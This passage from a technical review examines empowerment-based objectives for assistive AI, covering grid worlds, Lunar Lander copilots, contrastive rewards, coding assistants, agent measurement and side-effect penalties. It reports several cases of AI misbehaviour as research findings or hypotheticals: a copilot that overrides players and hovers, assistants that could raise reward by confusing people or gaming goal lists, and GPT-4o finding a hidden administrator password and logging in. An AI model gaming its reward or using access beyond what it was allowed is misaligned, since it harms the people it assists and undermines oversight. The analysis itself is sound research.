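| Infers it, with every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |

Inference works best when the list of goals is short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes puts a block on the true goal. The person then waits beside the block and gives no further evidence, so nothing changes until the trial ends after 1,000 steps. The empowerment assistant would move the block because the block restricts the person. The step counts exclude trials in which the person never reached the goal, so they make the failing assistants look faster than they are. With a better model of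 the person, an assistant might treat waiting beside a block as strong evidence about the goal, so the experiment shows a weakness of this form of inference more than of inference in general.

Sampling 1,000 trajectories at every step is too slow for an assistant that learns while a person uses it. For their second test, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a proxy, the variance of the final positions of 10 simulated random trajectories. In the grid world, the proxy's success rate was almost as high (99% and 100%), but it needed more steps (8.79 and 6.71).

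Variance can rank states differently from empowerment. A craft that can end up in either of two spots 10 metres apart, with equal probability, has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of information. One that can end up in any of eleven spots spread evenly over the same 10 metres has 3.46 bits but a variance of only 10. The proxy also includes scatter from noise, which is why Du and colleagues assume that the noise is small and the same everywhere.

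The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to try to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot sees the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and it overrides an input that it rates much worse than the best alternative. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with the proxy as a bonus, at λ = 0.001, and one without it. Both received the game's reward for landing in the right place, so the experiment tests empowerment as a supplement to a task reward, not a replacement for one.

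With simulated players, the bonus helped most when the player pressed a wrong button 30% of the time, raising successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made almost no difference for a player who tended to repeat the previous action (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it). Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, half starting with the bonus and half without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

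In the survey, participants rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7). They also reported somewhat more control (4.7 against 3.6), but ease was the only individual question on which the difference remained significant after correction for the number of questions. Participants explained in their comments that the copilot helped by slowing and steadying the craft, which reduced their sideways control somewhat but gave them time to steer.

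With a larger λ, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft on the ground can no longer move, so landing lowers the bonus even though it is the goal of the game. The small λ let the copilot learn to steady the craft without giving it enough incentive to prevent a landing.

### A contrastive reward for the assistant

Random trajectories say little about complicated environments, where most random behaviour leads nowhere. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, replaces them with recorded behaviour. The assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment:

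$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the assistant (the "robot"), a^H is the person's action, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. With γ = 0.9, the average is about ten steps.

To estimate the information, the assistant has to learn how much an action changes the probability of a later state:

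$$\ln\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

Suppose a person turns left or right equally often at a junction, and a box blocks the right-hand corridor. They end up on the left whichever way they turn, so that outcome has probability 1 whether or not we know the turn, and the logarithm is zero. After the assistant removes the box, a right turn always takes them to the right, but someone who hadn't seen the turn would give that outcome a probability of 1/2. The logarithm is now ln 2 nats, or 1 bit.

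Myers and colleagues learn this ratio with three networks, each of which outputs a vector:

- φ(s,a^R,a^H) encodes the current state and both agents' actions.
- φ'(s,a^R) encodes the same situation without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) encodes a later state.

The inner product φᵀψ is a score for how well a later state fits a situation. Contrastive training fits φ and ψ in both directions, picking the right later state for each situation and the right situation for each later state. The second pair, φ' and ψ, learns in the same way. After ideal training, the scores are

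$$\phi^\top\psi=\ln\frac{P(s^+|s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(s^+)},\qquad \phi'^\top\psi=\ln\frac{P(s^+|s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(s^+)}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both contain P(s⁺), the overall frequency of the later state, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$r=\big(\phi-\phi'\big)^\top\psi(s^+)=\ln\frac{P(s^+|s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+|s,a^R)}+\ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

This difference is the assistant's reward. On average, it equals the mutual information plus a constant. The constant doesn't change the best policy as long as the assistant can't change an episode's length. SAC trains the assistant to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards.

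The sum matters because the benefit of helping often comes later. In tests, an assistant that planned with γ = 0, and so took whichever action was most empowering right now, did far worse. Leaving the assistant's action out of φ and φ' slowed learning, especially with many obstacles. Myers and colleagues assumed that the vectors ψ follow a Gaussian distribution to derive a version that doesn't need a sampled s⁺, but it worked less well.

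### When influence implies reward

Myers and colleagues also asked when higher effective empowerment means that the person gets more of what they want. Their theorem has four assumptions. The person's reward comes from a distribution that treats all states alike. The person can eventually reach every state. The horizon is very long, with γ close to 1. Finally, the person is Boltzmann-rational: they choose an action with a probability proportional to e^{κQ}, where Q is the action's value to them and κ measures how reliably they pick the best. The theorem then gives

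$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{e}\,J$$

where J is the person's average return over all the rewards they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. More effective empowerment thus guarantees a higher minimum for the average return.

The proof begins with states far in the future. If every state stays reachable, a single action has no lasting direct effect on the person's state. It still helps predict where they will be much later, but only because it is evidence about their reward, which shapes everything they do afterwards. The mutual information between actions and distant states therefore can't exceed the mutual information between actions and the reward.

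The next step says that actions can reveal the reward only if they also earn something. A Boltzmann-rational person who values all actions equally picks at random and reveals nothing. But the squared bound that Myers and colleagues derive from this is too strong. Suppose κ = 1 and the person chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0, with each equally likely to be the better one. They pick the better action 73% of the time, which reveals 0.111 nats about the reward, while the bound allows only (0.731/e)² = 0.072. A weaker bound follows directly from the formula for Boltzmann choice:

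$$I(R;a^H\mid s)\;\le\;\kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(\text{chosen action})]-\mathbb{E}[Q(\text{random action})]\big)$$

In the example it allows 0.231 nats. The link between influence and reward still holds in this form, but it is loose for people who choose well. With κ = 10, half a nat of information guarantees an improvement of only 0.05 over random choice.

The first assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy, since most people want only a small fraction of the states they could bring about. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions require a correction term that favours commonly wanted states, and an assistant would have to learn from people which states those are. The theorem also applies in the limit of a long horizon, but the experiments used γ = 0.9.

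### Grid worlds and kitchens

In the block world from *AvE*, the contrastive method learned more slowly than the older method when there were two blocks, but eventually did as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, the contrastive method earned much more reward, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random.

The harder test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A simulated cook, trained by imitation, prepares dishes while the assistant passes ingredients and plates. The table shows the reward in three kitchens:

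| Kitchen | Contrastive | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive assistant performed best in every test. Its lead over reward inference is less impressive than it looks, because the inference method did about as well as random in two kitchens and much worse than random in Cramped Room. A comparison with a competent inference method might have given a different result.

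In one recorded episode in Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a soup sooner, but adding to the pot the cook had chosen gave the cook's choice a greater effect.

### When a coding assistant should stop

Programmers face a similar difficulty when an assistant suggests a long block of code that starts well but then solves the wrong problem. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

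They begin with a program that somebody has already written and cut it at a random point. A language model π̂ estimates how likely the rest is, token by token (a token is a short piece of text). The rule picks the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold η:

$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

Here ℓ₁:ₙ is the program up to the cut. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 2^−0.32, or 80%. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.41 after five, so the rule keeps the first four. The assistant then trains on these four tokens followed by a stop, and learns to end its suggestions at similar points. The model π̂ isn't given the task description, so text counts as predictable only if it can be predicted from the existing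 code.

The connection with empowerment is an upper bound. The information between the programmer's next token and the later program can't exceed the entropy of that token:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\mid\ell_{1:n})\le H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

If everybody would write the same thing next, writing it gives a programmer no influence, so the assistant may as well do it. But a choice that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence either. Choosing between two variable names has hardly any consequences, yet the rule makes the assistant stop there just as it would before a choice of algorithm. Like the bonuses for robots, the rule uses entropy as a proxy for influence.

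Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated programmer, the language model Gemma-3-27B, on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens itself. The training programs also came from Gemma, and nobody removed the ones that failed their tests. The table gives the share of problems solved with three different models as the assistant:

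| Assistant model | Trained to empower | Best fine-tuned alternative | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

The fine-tuned alternatives learned to continue the same programs for a fixed or random number of tokens, so the choice of stopping point probably explains most of why they did worse. The trained assistants again came first when a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, acted as the programmer. But with Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the trained version scored 21.8% against 19.8% for an untrained model limited to ten tokens, a gap about the size of the standard error. The average improvement of 192% reported in the abstract seems to come from a single comparison in this second test, 28.2% against 9.7%. The results include no run without an assistant, so they rank the assistants but don't show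 how much any of them helped.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained to empower, and the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which lets through continuations with a total probability as low as about 6%. This made the empowering assistant much less cautious than the simulated one.

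Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the empowering assistant (one-sided p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the accepted characters (9.6 per suggestion, compared with 12.9).

It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and each was about half as long. We can infer from these numbers that people accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, roughly 17 against 21. They may have liked it because it stopped at the right places or because it wrote less. A comparison with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short but stopped at arbitrary places would have helped to tell which. The study reports preferences and editing behaviour, but not whether the finished programs worked.

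### Measuring the influence of language-model agents

The same contrastive estimate can measure an AI agent's own influence. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner do this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* and propose this measurement as a test of general ability that doesn't require a list of tasks. Their method, EELMA, turns each text observation and action into a vector and then subtracts one score from another, as Myers and colleagues do.

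Counting is unreliable for text because the same situation can be described in many ways. When Song and colleagues paraphrased the observations in a text-based grid world, estimates from counting were off by 0.30 bits on average, while EELMA's were off by 0.05. Agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. In the grid world, an agent told to reason before acting had an effective empowerment of 0.19 bits, compared with 0.01 for one without that instruction.

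They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of copied websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding a price. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents reached the right pages but reasoned badly about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was a modest 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

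The exceptions matter to anyone who wants to use this quantity as an objective. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored well on the forum site while failing its tasks, because 40% of its runs had left the site for the real internet. In a customer-service test with retail tasks, the smallest models had the highest values. They made calls to tools that didn't exist, and each invalid call produced a different error message, which the estimate counted as influence.

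Song and colleagues also hid an administrator's password on a website. GPT-4o found it and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an estimated value of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Such estimates could help flag when an agent gains access to something important. But an action's true value can't be negative, so the estimate for invalid details is off by at least 0.09 bits. One possible source of error is that adding the same number to all the scores of one observation doesn't change the loss, as printed. Myers and colleagues avoid this by training in both directions.

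### What the assistants still need to know

None of these assistants learns a reward, but all of them need information about the person. *AvE* simulates what the person could do, which requires knowing their possible actions and what each would lead to. The contrastive method requires recordings of the person's actions, which may be hard to observe outside a game. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by Franzmeyer and colleagues that doesn't need to observe actions, because it counts a person's choices from states alone. The coding assistant needs programs that people have written, or a good imitation of them.

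Somebody also has to choose which effects count and how soon they must appear. The lander's copilot considered only the craft's position. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could raise its reward without helping anyone. An assistant with a ten-step horizon has no reason to prepare for a choice the person will face after a hundred steps. All the methods consider only one person's influence, and Yang and colleagues show that increasing it can reduce a bystander's.

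Even with suitable choices, the person's options may be the wrong thing to protect. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who want a child. Having one would leave them with fewer places to go on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their empowerment might hinder them.

### If the person's policy is poor

Effective empowerment measures what people's actions achieve now, so an assistant that maximises it takes their present habits as given and has the least reason to open up options for people who have stopped looking for them. Suppose the person at the junction has learned that a box blocks the right-hand corridor and always turns left. If the assistant removes the box, the person's empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, but their effective empowerment stays at zero because they never turn right. Even if they turn right 5% of the time, it reaches only 0.29 bits.

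A similar problem arises when everyone wants the same thing. If everybody turns right and walks into the box, removing the box doesn't increase the information either, unless there are further choices behind it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that when people act deterministically on their goals, all the information their actions generate is about which goal they have. To recognise useful help, the assistant therefore needs data that covers different goals.

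Random button-pressing can score higher than expert behaviour, so the assistant can increase its reward by confusing the person. For example, suppose a panel has two labelled buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. Someone who wants the left lamp always presses the left button, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant removes the labels, the person presses at random, and their effective empowerment rises to 1 bit even though they get the lamp they want only half the time. The theorem's assumption of Boltzmann-rational choice rules out this kind of confusion, but the assistant's reward does not.

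When programmers make predictable mistakes, the rule trains the coding assistant to repeat them. If most programmers forget to handle an empty list, code that ignores the empty list is highly probable, so the assistant learns to write it for them. Removing faulty programs from the training data would help, but it requires tests or reviewers, and therefore some judgement about what the programs should do.

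Letting the person learn alongside the assistant may solve part of the problem. A person who notices the open corridor starts to use it, and the assistant's reward then reflects the change. But until that happens, the assistant has to keep the corridor open without any reward for doing so.

Maximising true empowerment would remove the dependence on habits, since it counts the corridor as soon as it is open. But it would also count options that nobody wants, which Myers and colleagues were trying to avoid. Heitzig and Potham instead measure how likely a person would be to achieve each of many possible goals if they pursued it. Confusion lowers this measure, as it should. But the assistant then needs to model how the person would pursue goals they may never have had.

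## Two interfaces: when more empowerment does not help the person

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant can serve a person badly by counting options that nobody wants. In their example, an assistant chooses between two interfaces, and the one that gives the person more empowerment leaves them unable to reach any of their goals.

### Four rooms and seven switches

A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and seven switches on the wall. Each switch can be up or down and has no effect on anything else. The person wants to enter one of the rooms, but the assistant doesn't know which. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait, which makes 12 possible actions. The assistant can unlock either the doors or the switches, but not both.

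With the switches unlocked, each step has eight possible results, because either one of the seven switches moves or nothing changes, as when the person waits or tries a locked door. Three steps therefore allow 8³ = 512 trajectories. Nothing is random, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors unlocked, the person either stays in the hall for all three steps or enters one of the four rooms at one of the steps and remains there. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

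An assistant that maximises empowerment unlocks the switches, and the person spends three steps trying a locked door. If it had unlocked the doors instead, the person would have reached their room on the first step, whichever room it was.

These figures count whole trajectories. If we count only final states, as in the original definition of empowerment, the person can reach 64 switch settings with one interface and five locations with the other. That is 6 bits and 2.32 bits, so the ranking stays the same.

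For N rooms, m switches and K steps, the switches give K log₂(m + 1) bits and the doors give log₂(NK + 1) bits. The first grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second only logarithmically, so with ten steps, seven switches would give 30 bits and four doors would give 5.36. With three steps, even two switches give 4.75 bits, more than the four doors.

The example depends on the assistant having to choose what to unlock. If it could unlock everything, empowerment would be higher than 9 bits and the person could get into their room. But real assistants face similar choices whenever options compete for a limited resource, such as screen space or the person's time.

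### Power as the ability to reach goals

Jobst Heitzig, a co-author of the example, had earlier proposed a measure of power that ranks the two interfaces correctly. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, he and Ram Potham start from a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal g is a set of states in which it counts as fulfilled. The capability C_g(s) is the discounted probability that the person would reach goal g from state s if they pursued it. It is 1 if s already fulfils the goal and 0 if the interaction ends without fulfilling it. In all other states,

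$$C_g(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]$$

where the average assumes that the person acts as the assistant's model predicts for somebody with that goal. Individual power combines the capabilities for all goals on the list:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal to the list must not change a person's power, and power across two unrelated situations must equal the sum of the power in each. They also require power to rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the exponent ζ must be greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2.

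A person who can bring about either of two goals with certainty has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If a coin toss decides between the goals whatever the person does, their capability for each goal is 0.5 and their power is log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit, while their empowerment would be zero. With ζ = 2, full control over k outcomes gives a power of log₂ k, and pure chance among them gives −log₂ k. This symmetry around zero is one of Heitzig and Potham's reasons for choosing ζ = 2.

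The measure also takes into account how well people choose. Suppose a person finds the item they want on a menu of k items with probability e³/(e³ + k − 1). Empowerment would rise with every item added, while individual power is highest at 19 items. But the person finds the item they want only 53% of the time on a menu of 19, compared with 83% on a menu of five. Even with ζ = 2, the measure is higher for the longer menu, although the person chooses from it much less reliably.

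In the hall, unlocking the doors gives the person four certain goals and therefore 2 bits of power. With the switches unlocked, all four capabilities are zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. (Heitzig and Potham rule out negative power by requiring that every state fulfil at least one goal on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement.)

### From reaching goals to having influence

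Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect capability and empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the trajectory ξ that results:

$$\text{Rev}(s)=I(G;\xi\mid s)=H(G\mid s)-H(G\mid\xi,s)$$

Goal revelation measures how much an observer who considers all goals equally likely would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. With four goals, it is at most 2 bits. The doors reach this maximum because the room the person enters shows which one they wanted. With the switches unlocked, the person tries a locked door and nothing changes, so the observer learns nothing.

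The three quantities, together with the directed information that the person's actual behaviour generates, form a chain:

$$B(s)\;\le\;\text{Rev}(s)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(s)$$

B is a guaranteed minimum for revelation, calculated from individual power. In the example, the values in bits are:

| | Switches unlocked | Doors unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from individual power, B | 0 | 2 |
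| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 |
| Directed information from actual behaviour | 0 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 9 | 3.70 |

Empowerment is at least as large as the directed information because it is the maximum over all ways of behaving, including the actual one. The 1.70-bit gap in the right-hand column comes from the choice of whether and when to enter a room, which a person who wants to be in a room does not use because they go there at once.

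Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The difference between the two is the information that the actions generate for reasons unrelated to the goal, such as random exploration. Suppose the state changes at random and the person presses a button when the state matches their goal. The states alone give no information about the goal, but the states and button presses together do. The usual theorem that information can only shrink along a chain from goal to actions to trajectory doesn't cover this case, because the person's actions also depend on the states they see, so directed information is needed.

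The lower limit B comes from considering an observer who watches the trajectory and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal it fulfilled. Provided no trajectory fulfils two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can be about the goal, given how often the guess is right. For four goals that the person reaches 80% of the time, with ζ = 1 and no discounting, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1.04 bits, so revelation is at least 0.96 bits.

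Individual power can't replace B in the chain, because it can be larger than empowerment. For example, the noisy agent from the grid-world section can reach state 1 with certainty and state 2 half the time. It has 0.322 bits of empowerment but log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits of individual power with ζ = 1.

The table also shows that the example counts against empowerment in the strict sense, but not necessarily against effective empowerment, which the contrastive assistant maximises. Somebody who only tries their door generates no information with the switches unlocked and 2 bits with the doors unlocked, so an assistant that measures actual behaviour would unlock the doors. But suppose that at each step there is a 20% chance that the person flips a random switch instead of trying their door. Their behaviour then generates 3.85 bits with the switches unlocked and 2.88 bits with the doors unlocked, so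 the same assistant would unlock the switches.

### Crossed wires

The second counterexample shows why maximising revelation instead of empowerment fails, even though revelation does not count the switches. A machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. An observer who sees a drink learns which one the person wanted, which is 1 bit, and otherwise learns nothing, so revelation is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 bits.

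Suppose somebody crosses the wires, so that the tea button produces coffee and the coffee button produces tea. If people keep pressing the button for the drink they want, an observer who knows about the wiring can infer what they want just as well as before. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 90% to zero. The minimum B falls from 0.53 bits to zero, as it should, because it depends on whether people reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a quantity cannot guarantee any level of success if it stays the same when the goals swap outcomes.

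Empowerment doesn't change either, since it measures what someone who knew the wiring could do. That may be fair for a person who uses the machine every day, because they will notice the fault after a cup or two and press the other button, which restores the 90%. The counterexample matters more for decisions that people make only once or can't reverse, because they have no chance to learn.

Indifference to labels is useful for an agent that learns its own skills. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) consider two versions of a game. In one, button A makes a character jump and button B makes it crouch; in the other, the buttons are swapped. They prove that an agent maximising empowerment treats the two versions as the same situation and transfers its skills from one to the other. It can do this because it doesn't matter to the agent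 which skill has which number, whereas a person who asks for tea cares which drink arrives.

An operator who wants to detect crossed wires in a system already in use therefore has to record success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a lower bound on revelation that needs only two numbers from the records: the share p of interactions that fulfil the goal the person was pursuing, and the average share q of all goals that an interaction fulfils, intended or not. The bound is

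$$\text{Rev}(s)\;\ge\;p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If people succeed 80% of the time and a typical interaction fulfils two goals out of ten, the bound is 1.2 bits. Unlike B, it allows goals to overlap. It can also be positive when people do worse than chance, so it has to be read together with the success rate. Calculating the bound requires knowing the success rate, to which it adds a correction for success by luck. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on the bound, because that would corrupt it as a measurement.

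### How often the measures disagree

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme. To test less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state offered eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the simulated person always chose the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

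On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation. Picking one of 50 states at random would produce agreement only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the result when they compare it to a coin flip. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.751, so the two measures put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order.

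The comparison between empowerment and B matters more to somebody who cares about people reaching their goals, because in this simulation B ranks states in the same order as individual power. The correlation between empowerment and B was 0.581, which means they ordered 79% of pairs of states the same way.

This setting makes empowerment and revelation more likely to agree. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and the person knows which action serves which goal, so there are no crossed wires. Each interaction lasts only one step, so no influence can come merely from timing. In larger environments, with eight outcomes and twelve actions, the correlation between empowerment and revelation fell to 0.700.

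Some of the remaining disagreement reflects a choice between values in which neither answer is obviously wrong. Suppose one state lets a person bring about two of the five outcomes with certainty but never the other three. In another state, the person can aim for any of the five but succeeds only 45% of the time, with failures spread evenly over the other four. Empowerment is higher in the first state (1 bit versus 0.23). Individual power with ζ = 1, the value in the simulation, is higher in the second (1.17 bits versus 1), because a person with a randomly chosen goal succeeds slightly more often there (45% of the time versus 40%). With ζ = 2, individual power is higher in the first state, as empowerment is.

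### Counting only what matters

A defender of empowerment could reply that we should not have counted the switches. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and colleagues suggest changing an agent's behaviour by calculating empowerment from only part of its sensor input. For example, an agent that considers only its location sensors looks for places from which it can best influence where it will be. If we measure only location in the hall, the switches give zero bits and the doors still give 3.70, so the assistant unlocks the doors.

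This works in practice too. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When it covered only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball. In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and build tools, they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment from the ability to lower its own health. The agent could still observe these variables, and it learned to avoid and kill enemies. It typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a reward.

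In each case, someone had to know what was worth influencing. Many of Crafter's achievements are for collecting materials or making tools, so the inventory is a strong hint about what the game rewards. In the hall, we chose location because we knew the person wanted to be in a room. If one of the switches had controlled the heating and the person had been cold, measuring only location would have led the assistant to make the opposite mistake.

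An algorithm probably can't make this choice on its own. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the representations an empowerment-maximising agent learns can leave out features the agent has no influence over, such as the colour of a wall. But the person can control the switches, so such a representation would keep them. The switches are irrelevant because nobody cares about them, and an algorithm can't learn that from the dynamics.

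Choosing features therefore brings back a value judgement, although a weaker one than a reward requires. The designer has to say that location matters but not which room is best. How much this helps depends on how well the features match what people want. If the assistant could unlock either the four rooms or a hundred broom cupboards, empowerment over location would be higher with the cupboards. The designer could treat all the cupboards as a single outcome, but after enough such corrections, the list of outcomes is in effect a list of goals. The crossed wires remain a problem whichever features the designer chooses, because swapping tea and coffee doesn't change how many drinks a person can get.

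Leaving all the variables in is also a judgement, because it amounts to guessing that people care equally about every difference between states. Ji and colleagues' theorem in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which links empowerment to later reward, assumes that the possible rewards favour no direction in advance. That assumption fails in the hall, where everything the person might want depends on location and nothing depends on the switches.

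### Choosing the list of goals

Individual power has the same difficulty, and it is easier to see because somebody must write down the list of goals. The formula gives every goal equal weight, so the result depends on how finely the list divides them. Suppose the list has a separate goal for each of ten coffees and one goal for tea. A machine that makes only the ten coffees gives a person log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of power, and one that makes tea and two of the coffees gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the list contains only "coffee" and "tea", the first machine gives 0 bits and the second gives 1, so the ranking reverses.

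Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such lists are open to mistakes and manipulation. They consider deriving the goals from the assistant's model of the world instead, in the simplest case by making every state a goal. In the hall, this would bring back the original problem. The person could reach 64 states with the switches unlocked and only five with the doors unlocked, so unlocking the switches would now give more individual power too.

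If the assistant learns the list of goals itself and is then scored on that list, it can raise its score by including goals that people already reach easily. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" sets of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that an assistant maximising individual power can game the choice of goals.

People can at least inspect the list and argue about it, whereas the weight that empowerment gives to seven useless switches shows up only in what the assistant does. The list also doesn't have to stay fixed. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the assistant watches the person. If the updates were slow, the assistant would continue to protect options that the person hasn't shown any interest in, but if they were fast, it would behave much like the goal-inferring assistants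 in the block world and could make the same mistakes.

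## Side effects: an agent's own empowerment and a bystander's

The methods so far are all designed to increase empowerment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers reducing it as a general way to keep a robot from causing side effects, such as knocking over a vase while crossing a room. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase but can't list everything else it might damage. A penalty on the robot's influence over its surroundings might discourage all such damage without a list.

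### Penalising influence

Such a penalty could also discourage a robot from getting into positions where it could easily do damage. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that a cleaning robot not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no use for the water there. With the bucket, the robot can bring about more outcomes, so its empowerment is higher. A reward of R − λℰ therefore gives it a reason to leave the bucket outside.

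"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why penalising empowerment wouldn't quite work. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts power to a million homes gets only 1 bit from it. Being able to switch ten desk lamps on and off independently gives the agent 10 bits, so the penalty would treat the lamps as ten times worse. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, each action sequence leaves a different record, so empowerment reaches its maximum even if the agent changes nothing else.

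The penalty can also encourage an agent to destroy things. Suppose a robot works next to a vase and can break it or leave it alone at every step. This choice gives the robot 1 bit of empowerment while the vase is intact and none once it is broken. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the penalties add up to 10λ if the robot never breaks the vase, but only λ if it breaks the vase in the first step.

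*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. Another idea is to penalise the robot for losing empowerment, since breaking a vase removes options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty would miss some damage. If a robot in a sushi restaurant replaces a dish on the conveyor belt with a vase, it loses some options and gains others, so its empowerment may stay the same.

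Their own penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. It averages the loss of reachability over all states y:

$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(b;y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

In the simplest version, R(x;y) is 1 if the robot can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are 16 states, and the robot can reach eight from the baseline but only the other eight from where it is now. Empowerment over a long enough horizon is 3 bits in both cases, but the penalty is 8/16 = 0.5 because the robot has lost access to eight states.

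*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a related penalty that replaces the states y with a set of auxiliary rewards. It averages |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|, the change in how much of each reward r the agent could earn. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which helps avoid incentives to preserve particular capabilities, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

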